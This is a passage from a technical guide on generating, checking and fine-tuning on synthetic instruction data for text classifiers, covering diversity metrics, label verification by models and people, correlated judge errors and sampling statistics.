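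Verb-noun counts work poorly for classification. Wang and colleagues could extract a verb and its object from only 26,559 of their 52,445 instructions. The rest included questions and sentences such as "Classify whether this tweet contains political content or not." Their chart of the 20 most common verbs, with four objects for each, covers 14% of the dataset. In a set made up entirely of classification tasks, most verbs would be "classify", "decide" or "label", so a developer would learn almost nothing from them about the decisions each task requires.

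A more direct method is to have a language model name the decision in each instruction and then count the names. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time, using Claude Fable 5 to record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. They summarised such shares as an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of instructions with idea i. If 80 of 100 instructions ask for sentiment, 10 for topic and 10 for spam, the effective number is 1.9, compared with a plain count of three. The set is therefore about as varied as one with two equally common tasks. Because two nearly equal tasks could also give 1.9, reports should give the largest share next to the effective number.

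This method depends on how the model assigns names. Some of the 750 answers listed several metaphors as options. When Schaeffer and colleagues excluded those answers, the effective number fell from 6.23 to 1.86. For instructions, a fixed list of decisions would prevent the model from assigning a new name to every rewording.

When it is unclear whether two instructions describe the same task, a developer can run both on the same 50 texts with a strong model and compare the labels. If "positive" nearly always matches "approval", and "negative" matches "disapproval", the tasks are near-duplicates even if their wording differs. The 50 texts should include some where the answers might differ, such as an angry tweet in support of a strike.

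### Adding a memory

In *Dynamic Context Evolution* (April 2026), Ryan Lingo and Rajeev Chhajer of the Honda Research Institute measured how repetition builds up over a long run. They had GPT-5 mini write five ideas per call for 200 calls, with no memory between calls. They then measured the share of ideas from the last 50 calls that were near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50, meaning that their embeddings had a similarity above 0.85. The share was 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for sustainable packaging ideas. Tasks for a single business may repeat more like exam questions than packaging ideas, because a housing association's inbox, like an introductory course, covers a limited number of topics.

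Their method makes three additions:

- **A filter for obvious ideas.** The generator estimates how likely another model would be to suggest the same idea. Software discards the idea if the estimate is 0.10 or higher.
- **A memory.** Software stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects any new one with a similarity above 0.85 to a stored one.
- **A changing prompt.** Each prompt lists the ten latest ideas, five from crowded areas and the number of ideas in each category. It also gives one of four directions in rotation, which are to fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry or work under an extreme constraint.

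Lingo and Chhajer tested different combinations on packaging ideas. They averaged the near-duplicate rates for versions they ran more than once, but the cluster counts come from a single run.

| Version | Late near-duplicates | Clusters after 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 5.6% | 2 |
| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Memory | 0% | 9 |
| Changing prompt | 2.8% | 17 |
| Obviousness filter and memory | 0% | 2 |
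| Changing prompt and memory | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18 |

The zero near-duplicate rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the memory rejects examples with similarity above 0.85 and the test counts near-duplicates using the same threshold and embedding model. With a different embedding model, the full method still had no near-duplicates, but the version without additions had only 0.8% in the run that was checked.

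The cluster counts are also not very reliable. Two more runs of the plain prompt produced 14 and 17 clusters instead of 2, while the full method stayed at 17 or 18. When the researchers lowered the minimum cluster size from five ideas to three, the plain prompt averaged 32.7 clusters and the full method 19.7. By the end of a run, the full method retained 23.6% of its initial combined score for how surprising and new the ideas were, and the plain prompt retained 20.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.50).

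The changing prompt and the memory seem worth copying, since together they worked as well without the obviousness filter as with it. The changing prompt can also save calls because the memory rejects fewer ideas. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator, the memory rejected 30.1% of ideas when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed. The full method cost $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 ideas.

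The obviousness filter is harder to justify for classification. In the run without additions, it would have removed 852 of 1,000 ideas, 826 of which were not near-duplicates. The generator's estimates also had almost no correlation (−0.065) with an idea's distance from the centre of the set, which measures how typical the idea is. Users will often ask for obvious tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, so a training set should contain some.

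Filtering can also leave too little data to train on. Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to sort the generated exam questions into categories:

| Data | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 355 | 83.8% |
| Full method, cut-off 0.85 | 54 | 12.7% |
| Full method, cut-off 0.90 | 164 | 44.9% |

They conclude that the strict cut-off made the dataset too small. The dataset probably was too small, but the duplicate filter was not the main reason. At 0.85, it accepted 919 of the 1,000 questions. The researchers then dropped every category with fewer than ten examples, which left 247 questions, and this comparison used only the largest categories. The generator had made up the category names as it went along, and for packaging it used 707 names for 950 ideas.

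The scores are weak evidence as well. Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on questions from the same generated set as its training data, so the 83.8% score may partly come from near-copies of training questions in the test set. The 12.7% score comes from only 14 test questions. With packaging ideas, the looser cut-off lowered F1 from 30.5% to 14.2%, but it also raised the number of categories from 9 to 22. For instruction data, it would be safer to decide on the label lists before generating the data and to check how many examples of each label remain after filtering.

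### Asking for several ideas at once

*Verbalized sampling* means prompting the model for several answers and the probability of each. Unlike a memory, it needs no extra software. For the housing association, this could mean requesting five ways to classify tenants' messages, with their probabilities.

*Verbalized Sampling* compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The diversity scores below are averages over several models on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less similar answers. The last column shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on maths problems after training on 1,000 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote for each type of request.

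| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 26.1% |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 30.5% |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 32.7% |

Before this training, Qwen scored 27.2%, so the questions written one at a time made it slightly worse. The plain list accounts for 4.4 of the 6.6 points between the top and bottom rows, and for most of the extra diversity in jokes. Jang and colleagues' experiment with the 70/30 split and similar targets also found no difference between a list and stated probabilities. Requesting several ideas together matters most. Adding probabilities takes little effort and may help a bit more.

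The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.01, and lower thresholds gave more varied results. For classification tasks, this has the same drawback as the obviousness filter, because it steers the generator away from ordinary tasks. A developer could collect the ordinary tasks first and use a low threshold for later batches.

The researchers used five answers per call because quality fell when the list was too long. One-sentence tasks are easier to write than competition maths problems, so Microsoft's 20 per list may still be reasonable. Generating many lists still requires a memory of earlier lists or a prompt that changes between calls. None of these experiments generated classification tasks.

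### Letting code choose the subject

An *attribute list* takes some of the choice away from the generator. The developer writes down the features that a task can have, with several values for each, and code picks one value per feature for every prompt. A list for the housing association might include:

| Attribute | Example values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | heating, noise, rent, parking | 8 |
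| Writer | tenant, neighbour, contractor | 5 |
| Decision | urgency, who should reply, whether the message is a complaint | 6 |
| Number of labels | 2, 3, 4 or 6 | 4 |

This gives 8 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 960 combinations. These attributes vary the tasks themselves, unlike Microsoft's random settings for length and clarity. The code should skip combinations that don't make sense, such as six labels for whether a message is a complaint.

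The random choice has to happen in code. A model told to "choose a random subject" would favor some subjects, perhaps heating, just as it favors 42 when asked for a random number. A model can help draft the values, but the developer should ask for a long list in one reply and then edit it.

The evidence for changing the prompt this way is mostly indirect. In *Dynamic Context Evolution*, 98.0% of ideas written under an extreme constraint passed the filters, compared with 90.8% when the prompt asked the generator to fill the emptiest categories. When Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate answers to opinion surveys, shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error against real survey results by 21%.

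Using attribute lists for the texts too can introduce a style leak, such as an angry tone that appears more often with "emergency" than with "repair". The code should choose attributes like tone independently of the label unless the two are also related in real messages.

### Using several generators

Mixing models may add less variety than expected, because different models can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and found that the average similarity between two models ranged from 71% to 82%. In one case, two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

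Those averages are less striking given Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that different ideas for the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7. However, similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data as among those pairs of different ideas. Some of the overlap between models therefore seems real, but nobody in this dispute has measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

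Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested the idea more directly with 18 open models. They collected 50 answers per question, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones and divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. The results for two sets of questions were:

| Choice of model | Questions from real chats | Curated questions |
|---|---|---|
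| Best single model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Best two models, half the answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| A random model for each question | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| The best model for each question, chosen afterwards | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Using the two best models together helped on one set and hurt on the other. Picking a model at random for each question was worse than always using the best one, so adding generators does not guarantee more useful variety. The last row shows how much matching each question to a suitable model could add. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict that match, and it reached 26.3% on the chat questions. A developer with only a few domains could instead try each generator on a small batch from every domain and count the distinct, valid tasks it produces.

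In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (November 2025), Schaffelder and Gatt studied how mixing sources of training data affects the model trained on it. They kept the questions from an existing dataset and changed only which models wrote the answers. Either one Llama 3.1 model wrote them all, or four models of similar size from different developers each wrote some. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the answers and measured the perplexity of its writing, which is lower for text that the original Llama predicts easily.

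For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity was 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on the mixture and 2.68 after training on human answers. The mixture kept the model's writing a little less predictable than one model's answers did, but far from the result with human data. It also made the model better at predicting human text. The variety of meanings changed much less.

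The single source was always a Llama model, as was the model being trained, so the mixture differed in model family as well as in the number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of variety from other effects of mixing. The study is relevant to the style of generated texts, but it doesn't show whether several generators would write more varied instructions, because the questions never changed.

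### More variety, more wrong labels

Pushing a generator away from its usual output also makes mistakes more likely. Chung, Kamar and Amershi measured this in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) on eight classification tasks, including film review sentiment and clickbait detection. GPT-3 wrote at least 5,600 texts per task, each for a given label. The researchers tried raising the temperature from 0.3 to as much as 1.3. They also tried suppressing the 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that GPT-3 had used most often so far.

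Both methods made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate. Suppression had the larger effect on both variety and accuracy. In film reviews, for example, "great" and "boring" are common because they express the sentiment that the label describes, so a text without such words is more likely not to match its label.

The researchers then corrected the labels and trained new classifiers. They report three differences in accuracy, of 9.4, 14.4 and 17.8 points, from which the whole table follows:

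| Data | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, no suppression | starting point | +6.0 points |
| High temperature and suppression | +9.4 points | +23.8 points |

Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 14.4 points for the more varied data and 6.0 points for the less varied data. The extra variety improved accuracy even with the wrong labels, but the improvement was nearly twice as large once the labels were corrected. A developer with a limited budget for checking labels should therefore spend it on the most varied part of the data.

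Checking every label may not be necessary. In another test, Chung and colleagues corrected only 180 labels per dataset and used them to train small classifiers that adjusted the rest. Models trained on the adjusted data beat GPT-3 prompted with a few examples, while models trained on the uncorrected data had not, on average.

These gains are probably optimistic. No person corrected the labels in these tests. For seven of the eight tasks, the corrections came from a classifier trained on the original human-labelled data, which a developer who needs generated data wouldn't have. Newer models may also keep to the requested label better at high temperatures.

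Chung and colleagues also tried deleting texts that fitted none of the labels, which made up about a fifth of a sample from the task on emotions in tweets. Deleting them had no consistent effect on accuracy. In instruction data, a developer could keep many of these texts by adding a defined "other" label to the instruction and relabelling all the task's texts using the expanded set of labels.

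## Checking instructions and labels before training

Tests for leakage and repetition detect patterns across a whole dataset, so they can miss nonsensical instructions and wrong labels. Four kinds of check find these faults. From cheapest to most expensive, they are format rules, consistency rules, relabelling by a second model, and human review. A developer should run them in that order to avoid paying people to find broken rows that code can reject for almost nothing.

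### Rules that code can check

Format rules require each row to have an instruction, a text and a label that the instruction allows. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues also discarded instances whose output just repeated the input. An instruction that lists four labels but has texts for only three is worth flagging. The generator may have avoided the fourth label, or no text may fit its definition.

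Consistency rules compare rows. *Self-Instruct*, for example, has a rule against different labels for the same text under one instruction. Reading some of the conflicting rows before deleting them can reveal a problem with the instruction. If a message about a noisy boiler is labelled "repair" in one row and "emergency" in another, the instruction may not make clear whether a strange noise counts as a danger. That ambiguity would also affect every other message about noises, including those that appear only once.

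Generated texts rarely repeat word for word, so this rule rarely applies unless the developer creates repeats on purpose. For example, the developer can label a few hundred texts under two wordings of the same instruction and check that the labels match. If the rule changes as well as the wording, as with the gaming forum's two rules on cheating, some labels should change. If none do, the labeller is probably ignoring the instruction.

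### Labels from a second model

The next check is to have another model label each row without seeing the first label. This works best when the second model's task is easier than the classifier's will be. Hoover and colleagues did this for DynaBench, the dataset they built to train and test DynaGuard.

People wrote the first rules by hand, choosing from 204 industries and 25 general topics, such as discounts, medical privacy and tone. The team then expanded the rules with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and removed ambiguous or badly worded ones. A typical policy combines three or four rules, but a few have more than 80.

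Small models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) wrote most of the conversations. GPT-4o, a larger model, then judged each conversation against one rule at a time, and the conversation counted as a violation if it broke any rule in its policy. Hoover and colleagues chose this method because general-purpose models perform best when judging a single rule. The guard model has to check the whole policy at once, so it can learn a harder task than the one GPT-4o performed.

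This method has a weakness, which is that small errors add up. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports a violation for 1% of the rules that a conversation follows, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a harmless conversation gets the wrong label is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a policy with *n* rules, or about 4% for four rules, 10% for ten and 55% for 80. Developers should check the policies with the most rules separately.

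A model's confidence in its labels can also help decide which ones people should check. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built a set of about 60,000 pairs, each containing a policy and a record of what an AI agent did on a website. People labelled some of the pairs, and an open model with 120 billion parameters labelled the rest by imitating their decisions. A person reviewed the pairs where the model had low confidence or gave inconsistent answers. This is a good use of reviewers' time, but it can't catch mistakes that the model makes with confidence.

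### A debate over each label

*BARRED* (April 2026) has several copies of one model argue about each label. Its developers, Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi, choose the label before the text, so some texts don't fit. They use GPT-5-mini for every role, in these steps:

1. The generator writes a difficult text for the chosen label and gives its reasons.
2. An advocate defends the label and never changes its position.
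3. Two judges decide separately which label is correct. One has instructions to be lenient with borderline cases and the other to be strict.
4. If they don't both choose the intended label, the judges read the other arguments and decide again.
5. The text passes if both judges choose the intended label in the same round. If not, the generator rewrites it in response to their objections, and after too many failures the software discards it.

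One of the rules forbids a customer-service assistant to reveal the GPS location of individual employees. When asked for a conversation that follows this rule, the generator wrote one in which the assistant lists the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the assistant refuses and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead. The rewrite is a much more useful "allowed" example than a conversation with no coordinates, and deleting the failed text would not have produced it.

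The judges don't always agree after a debate. In another case, the two judges disagreed about whether a customer had repeated the same question about a bet. After reading each other's arguments, they swapped answers and so still disagreed.

To measure the effect of the debate, the researchers trained a model on data made with and without it. On a human-labelled test, the model scored 0.85 with the debate, 0.58 with no checks, and 0.53 when a single model criticised and rewrote its own texts. The researchers don't name the task or the trained model behind these figures. The debate version also scored 0.99 on a generated test, but no result in their main comparison matches both scores. The closest is Qwen2.5-14B on detecting health advice, with 0.85 and 0.98. That model scored 0.60 on the same human-labelled test before any training, so if this is the right match, training on the unchecked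 data didn't improve its score.

The human-labelled tests had between 112 and 200 items. On tests of that size, a 27-point gap is far too large to be chance, but a 5-point gap could be. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the full procedure helped on one task, but poor evidence that self-correction is worse than no check at all.

It also doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Mazza and Levi didn't test two judges voting without an advocate, which would take less computation and might work as well. The advocate could even do harm, because it always argues for accepting the text and may persuade a judge to accept a wrong label. Saving the first-round votes would let a person read the cases where a judge changed its vote. Both researchers work at Plurai, which published the method's code, so these are a developer's results for its own method.

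### When the judge makes the same mistakes

If GPT-5-mini misinterprets a rule, the generator, the advocate and both judges may all make the same error. This is a real risk in *BARRED*, because GPT-5-mini matched only 73% of the human labels for health advice when prompted directly.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. He then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and converted this into a number of independent votes:

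independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

*k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

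Many of these sentence pairs were unclear to people too, so the 9.1% is probably too pessimistic for a well-written instruction. But the judges' errors were also correlated on clearer pairs. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason before they answered made their errors more alike.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rows, each with one of two possible labels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A second model, also wrong 10% of the time, labels the same rows, and the developer keeps only those where the two labels agree.

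| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 810 rows | 845 rows |
| Both labels wrong | 10 rows | 45 rows |
| Rows kept | 820 | 890 |
| Wrong labels among the rows kept | 1.2% | 5.1% |

Relabelling is still worth doing in the second case, because it halves the error rate. However, high agreement between two models can't replace a check by people. The developer sees 89% agreement instead of 82% and may well conclude that the data is better, although it has four times as many wrong labels.

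Researchers disagree about whether a judge from another developer is much safer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was 0.44 within a developer and 0.39 between developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. However, he had only two pairs from the same developer, so his evidence is thin. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so a stronger judge isn't necessarily more independent.

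Even a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another kind of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may have occurred where the human raters disagreed, or where the written criteria left out a convention that the raters followed.

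Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For generated data, a developer could have people label 300 rows, then count how often the generator and the judge are wrong on the same row, which would replace the assumed figure in the table above.

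If a rule is precise enough, ordinary code can act as the second labeller. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, generated policies for AI agents from templates such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]", each with a small program that checks the rule. If the limit on transfers is $500, the program compares the amount with 500, so it can't misread the policy the way a language model might. For their test set, they kept only cases where the program gave a definite answer and a person approved the language model's label. The housing association could use code for a rule about how many days a repair is overdue, but not for one about whether a tenant is in danger.

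### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also rate texts higher when they resemble its own, which is a separate problem from making the same mistakes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether this bias extends to texts by a model trained on the judge's writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the small models' answers to new questions.

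The researchers scored the bias by comparing two judges. A score of 20% could mean that each judge preferred its own student in 60% of comparisons, while the other judge preferred that student in 40%. The average score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one small model and 28% with another. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, and all the high scores involved Gemini.

Several later studies question how researchers measure a judge's preference for its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own answers high marks because they are better, so the study compares those marks with trusted judgements of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that on hard questions a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. It therefore proposes comparing how often the judge does this with how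 often it chooses an equally poor answer from another model.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controlled for quality and found no significant self-preference across ten judges, although individual judges differed a lot. By contrast, a November study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. The judges favoured answers from the same model family by about as much. Hiding the model names made very little difference.

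This dispute is about long answers, where style can influence a judge. A class label such as "repair" has no style, so favouritism is probably a smaller risk for labels than shared errors. Favouritism could matter more when a judge rates whole rows, because it may approve an awkward instruction or an unrealistic text that resembles its own writing. Asking the judge to follow the instruction and label the text, instead of rating the row, avoids most of this problem.

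### How many rows people need to check

The best-known manual check of generated instruction data is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, one of the researchers behind *Self-Instruct* looked at 200 random instructions written by GPT-3, with one instance of each, and answered four questions:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
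| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three parts valid? | 54% |

Only 4% of the instances had an acceptable output and a fault elsewhere, so checking the outputs alone was enough to find nearly all the bad rows. Training on this data still improved GPT-3 greatly. Wang and colleagues suggest that even faulty instances were mostly in the right format or partly correct. That was enough to teach a model that could hardly follow instructions. These results are less reassuring for a classifier, because a label is usually right or wrong.

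A sample of 200 also leaves some uncertainty. The margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 200, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points, so the true share of fully valid instances was probably between 47% and 61%. Figures for classification alone would be much less certain, because a random sample of 200 would include only around 44 classification tasks, giving a margin of about 15 points.

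This formula doesn't work when the reviewer finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose the reviewer checks 300 random rows and all of them are correct. If 1% of the dataset were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct rows would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate of 1% is therefore still barely plausible, and in a dataset of 50,000 rows that would be 500 wrong labels. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a check that finds no errors is 3 divided by the number of rows checked. If the reviewer finds three errors in 300 rows, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

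These limits apply to the dataset as a whole. With 100 instructions, a random sample of 300 rows includes only about three rows for each, so one badly worded instruction could easily go unnoticed. A second sample, with a fixed number of rows from each instruction or label, is better for finding such faults, though the random sample is better for estimating the overall error rate.

For DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues checked small batches while they were still improving the prompts. In each round, people labelled 40 examples, and the team planned to generate the full dataset once people agreed with at least 90% of the generated labels. This took four rounds. Small batches can reveal obvious problems with little labelling, but passing one is weak evidence that the true agreement rate is at least 90%. If the true rate were 85%, a batch of 40 would still pass about a quarter of the time by luck.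 If it stayed at 85% for four rounds, the chance of at least one pass would be about 70%.

The check of the finished dataset was much stronger. Three reviewers divided up 743 training examples, 399 labeled "pass" and 344 labeled "fail". The sample deliberately included more difficult cases, with a median of ten rules and six conversation turns, compared with four and two in the full training set. The reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

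Hoover and colleagues also report a *kappa* of 0.85. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this sample, 53.7% of the labels were "pass" and 46.3% were "fail". If the reviewers used the two labels in about the same proportions as the dataset, chance agreement would be 0.537² + 0.463² = 50.3%. Kappa is then (0.926 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.85, which matches the published figure.

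The same 92.6% agreement would mean much less in an unbalanced dataset. If 95% of the conversations were harmless, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa only 0.22. A reviewer could reach 90% agreement by labeling almost every conversation harmless, so a report should give kappa as well as the percentage.

DynaBench's labels seem good for generated data, particularly since the full set should be easier to label than this sample. But only one person checked each example, so some of the 55 or so disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes. Several people labeled the same 25 examples from the test set, which Hoover and colleagues wrote with much more human involvement. These labelers agreed with each other every time and with the dataset's label 96% of the time. This is encouraging, but with only 25 examples, the true rate of disagreement between people could still be about one in ten.

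The reasons for disagreements can be as useful as their number. When people relabelled 287 of Wen and colleagues' pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. Most of the disagreements involved an ambiguous policy or a record that took specialist knowledge to interpret. For example, one policy requires an agent to confirm the user's intent before clicking on "My Account", but it is unclear whether the user's original request counts as confirmation. The developer has to rewrite an instruction like this and relabel all its rows, because correcting individual labels would leave the next labeller with the same question.

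Reviewers should also work without seeing the existing label, since it is easy to accept one that looks reasonable. In a blind review of 100 cases from Shang and colleagues' test set, agreement was 98%, with a kappa of 0.96. These cases had already passed both the program and a human check, so the result shows how clean a carefully filtered test set can be. It doesn't apply to their training data, which a language model labeled.

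### An acceptance sheet

A written record makes it harder to start training just because the data is ready. It should include the exact version of every model, because "GPT-4o", for example, can refer to several versions that behave differently. Researchers often leave out such details. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 security papers that used language models and looked for nine common problems, including unclear model versions and inaccurate generated labels. Every paper had at least one, but the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems they had.

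The sheet can't guarantee that the data is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still harm the model trained on it.

The limits in this example are suggestions for an ordinary classifier such as the housing association's, and a safety-critical classifier would need stricter limits. The developer should set the limits before looking at any results.

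| What to record | Stop training if |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, dates and prompts for generation and labelling | Nobody can trace a row back to the model and prompt that produced it. |
| Number of rows that failed each format rule | Any remaining row has a label that its instruction doesn't allow. |
| Conflicting labels for the same text, counted by instruction | One instruction still produces conflicts after a rewrite. Remove it. |
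| Agreement with a second model, separately for each label | One label has much lower agreement than the rest. |
| Size of the random human sample, number of wrong labels and highest plausible error rate | The highest plausible error rate is above 3%. |
| Kappa between two people who label the same 100 rows | Kappa is below about 0.7. The instructions are probably unclear. |
| Rows where reviewers couldn't decide from the instruction | They make up more than 5% of the sample. |
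| Results of the leakage and duplicate tests | Surface features predict the labels and nobody can explain why. |

If the dataset fails, the developer should repair it and then draw a new random sample. Rechecking the old sample would mostly test whether the known errors had been corrected, and would give little evidence about the rows nobody has read.

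## Fine-tuning, and whether the model reads the instruction

Once a dataset passes its checks, code turns each instance into a prompt and an answer, and the model trains on those pairs. A model can learn to answer nearly all of them correctly without using the instruction, but it will then fail when a user changes the rule. Whether this happens depends largely on how the dataset combines texts with tasks.

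### From an instance to a loss

For the housing association, the prompt would contain the instruction, the tenant's message and the word "Answer:", and the target would be the label "repair". Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, trained models on patents this way, with the following loss:

L = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(ℓᵢ,ₜ | promptᵢ, ℓᵢ,₁ … ℓᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

*N* is the number of instances and ℓᵢ,ₜ is token *t* of the label for instance *i*. If "repair" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss for that instance is 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

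The loss sums over only the label's tokens, because the researchers masked the prompt. Without the mask, the model would also train to predict the instruction and the text. With a 150-token prompt and a one-token label, the label would supply only one of the 151 terms in the loss, and most of the training would go into imitating the generator's writing.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tried adding a small output layer with one output per class. It did about as well as having the model write the label, with no statistically significant difference. However, the layer's classes are fixed during training, so it doesn't suit a model that must accept a new label list with every request.

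When the model wrote its labels, the answer format had a large effect on F1. With Mistral 7B, F1 on a task with five classes was 0.850 for JSON, 0.785 for label names and 0.753 for a letter with each name. On a task where a patent could have several labels, the scores were 0.838, 0.277 and 0.262. Each score comes from a single training run. Answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong, so the larger gap on the patent task reflects differences in readable output more than in understanding of patents. In instruction data, the format should vary between instances, and each instruction should specify which one to use. Code should also shuffle the label list for each instance so that position doesn't reveal the answer.

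Embedding models don't write anything. They train with the contrastive loss described earlier, which moves a text closer to its correct label than to the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft added the instruction only to the text, so a developer can embed each label once and reuse it for every text. They trained on 2,048 examples at a time. Most of the wrong labels came from the rest of the batch, which creates two problems for classification:

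- If two texts in a batch are both "positive", each one's correct label counts as a wrong label for the other unless code removes it.
- A model can reject most labels from other tasks, such as "sports news" for a tenant's message, without reading the instruction.

A better wrong label would be correct for the same text under a different instruction, so the model would need the instruction to choose the right label.

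### When the text gives away the task

Suppose every product review in a dataset comes with a question about the product, and every tenant's message with a question about urgency. The model can work out the task from the text. Here is a review with three possible instructions:

> The kettle boils fast and looks lovely. It came three weeks late and nobody answered my emails.

| Instruction | Correct answer |
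|---|---|
| Judge only what the customer thinks of the product. Answer positive, negative or mixed. | positive |
| Judge only what the customer thinks of the delivery and service. Answer positive, negative or mixed. | negative |
| Judge what the customer thinks of the whole purchase. Answer positive, negative or mixed. | mixed |

If reviews appear only with the first instruction, a model can label every review correctly by always judging the product. It may then answer "positive" when a user asks about the delivery.

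When the data includes all three instructions, a model that ignores them can get at most one of the three answers right. Its lowest possible average loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of one third. A model that uses the instruction can get close to zero. But if sets like this make up only 10% of the instances, ignoring the instruction adds 0.11 to the average loss, so a few such sets may not be enough to change what the model learns.

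The three instructions share a label list so that the list alone doesn't reveal the task, as it would if the second instruction's labels were "late" and "on time".

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MUFFIN*, built a whole dataset by writing many tasks for each text. It has only 1,463 texts but 56,953 instructions, and each text appears in about 46 instances. They made the instructions in two ways:

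- ChatGPT listed features of a text, such as "this is a product review" or "it has positive emotion", and then used each feature as a hint for writing new tasks.
- GPT-4 went through human-written instructions from Super-NaturalInstructions and picked out those that fitted the text.

ChatGPT then wrote the answers. Because it had proposed far more writing tasks than classification tasks, the researchers converted some of the writing tasks into classification tasks. They had ChatGPT write wrong answers to go with the correct one, then shuffled the options and marked them with random letters, numbers or symbols. In a smaller trial with 11,500 instances, this conversion raised accuracy on unseen classification tasks from 29.8% to 32.8%.

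The full dataset gave better average results than eight others, but it wasn't always the best for classification. These are the accuracies on the classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions:

| Training data | T5-3B | T5-11B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUFFIN* | 33.8% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| *Dynosaur* | 27.0% | 42.0% | 44.4% |
| *Unnatural Instructions* | 32.6% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
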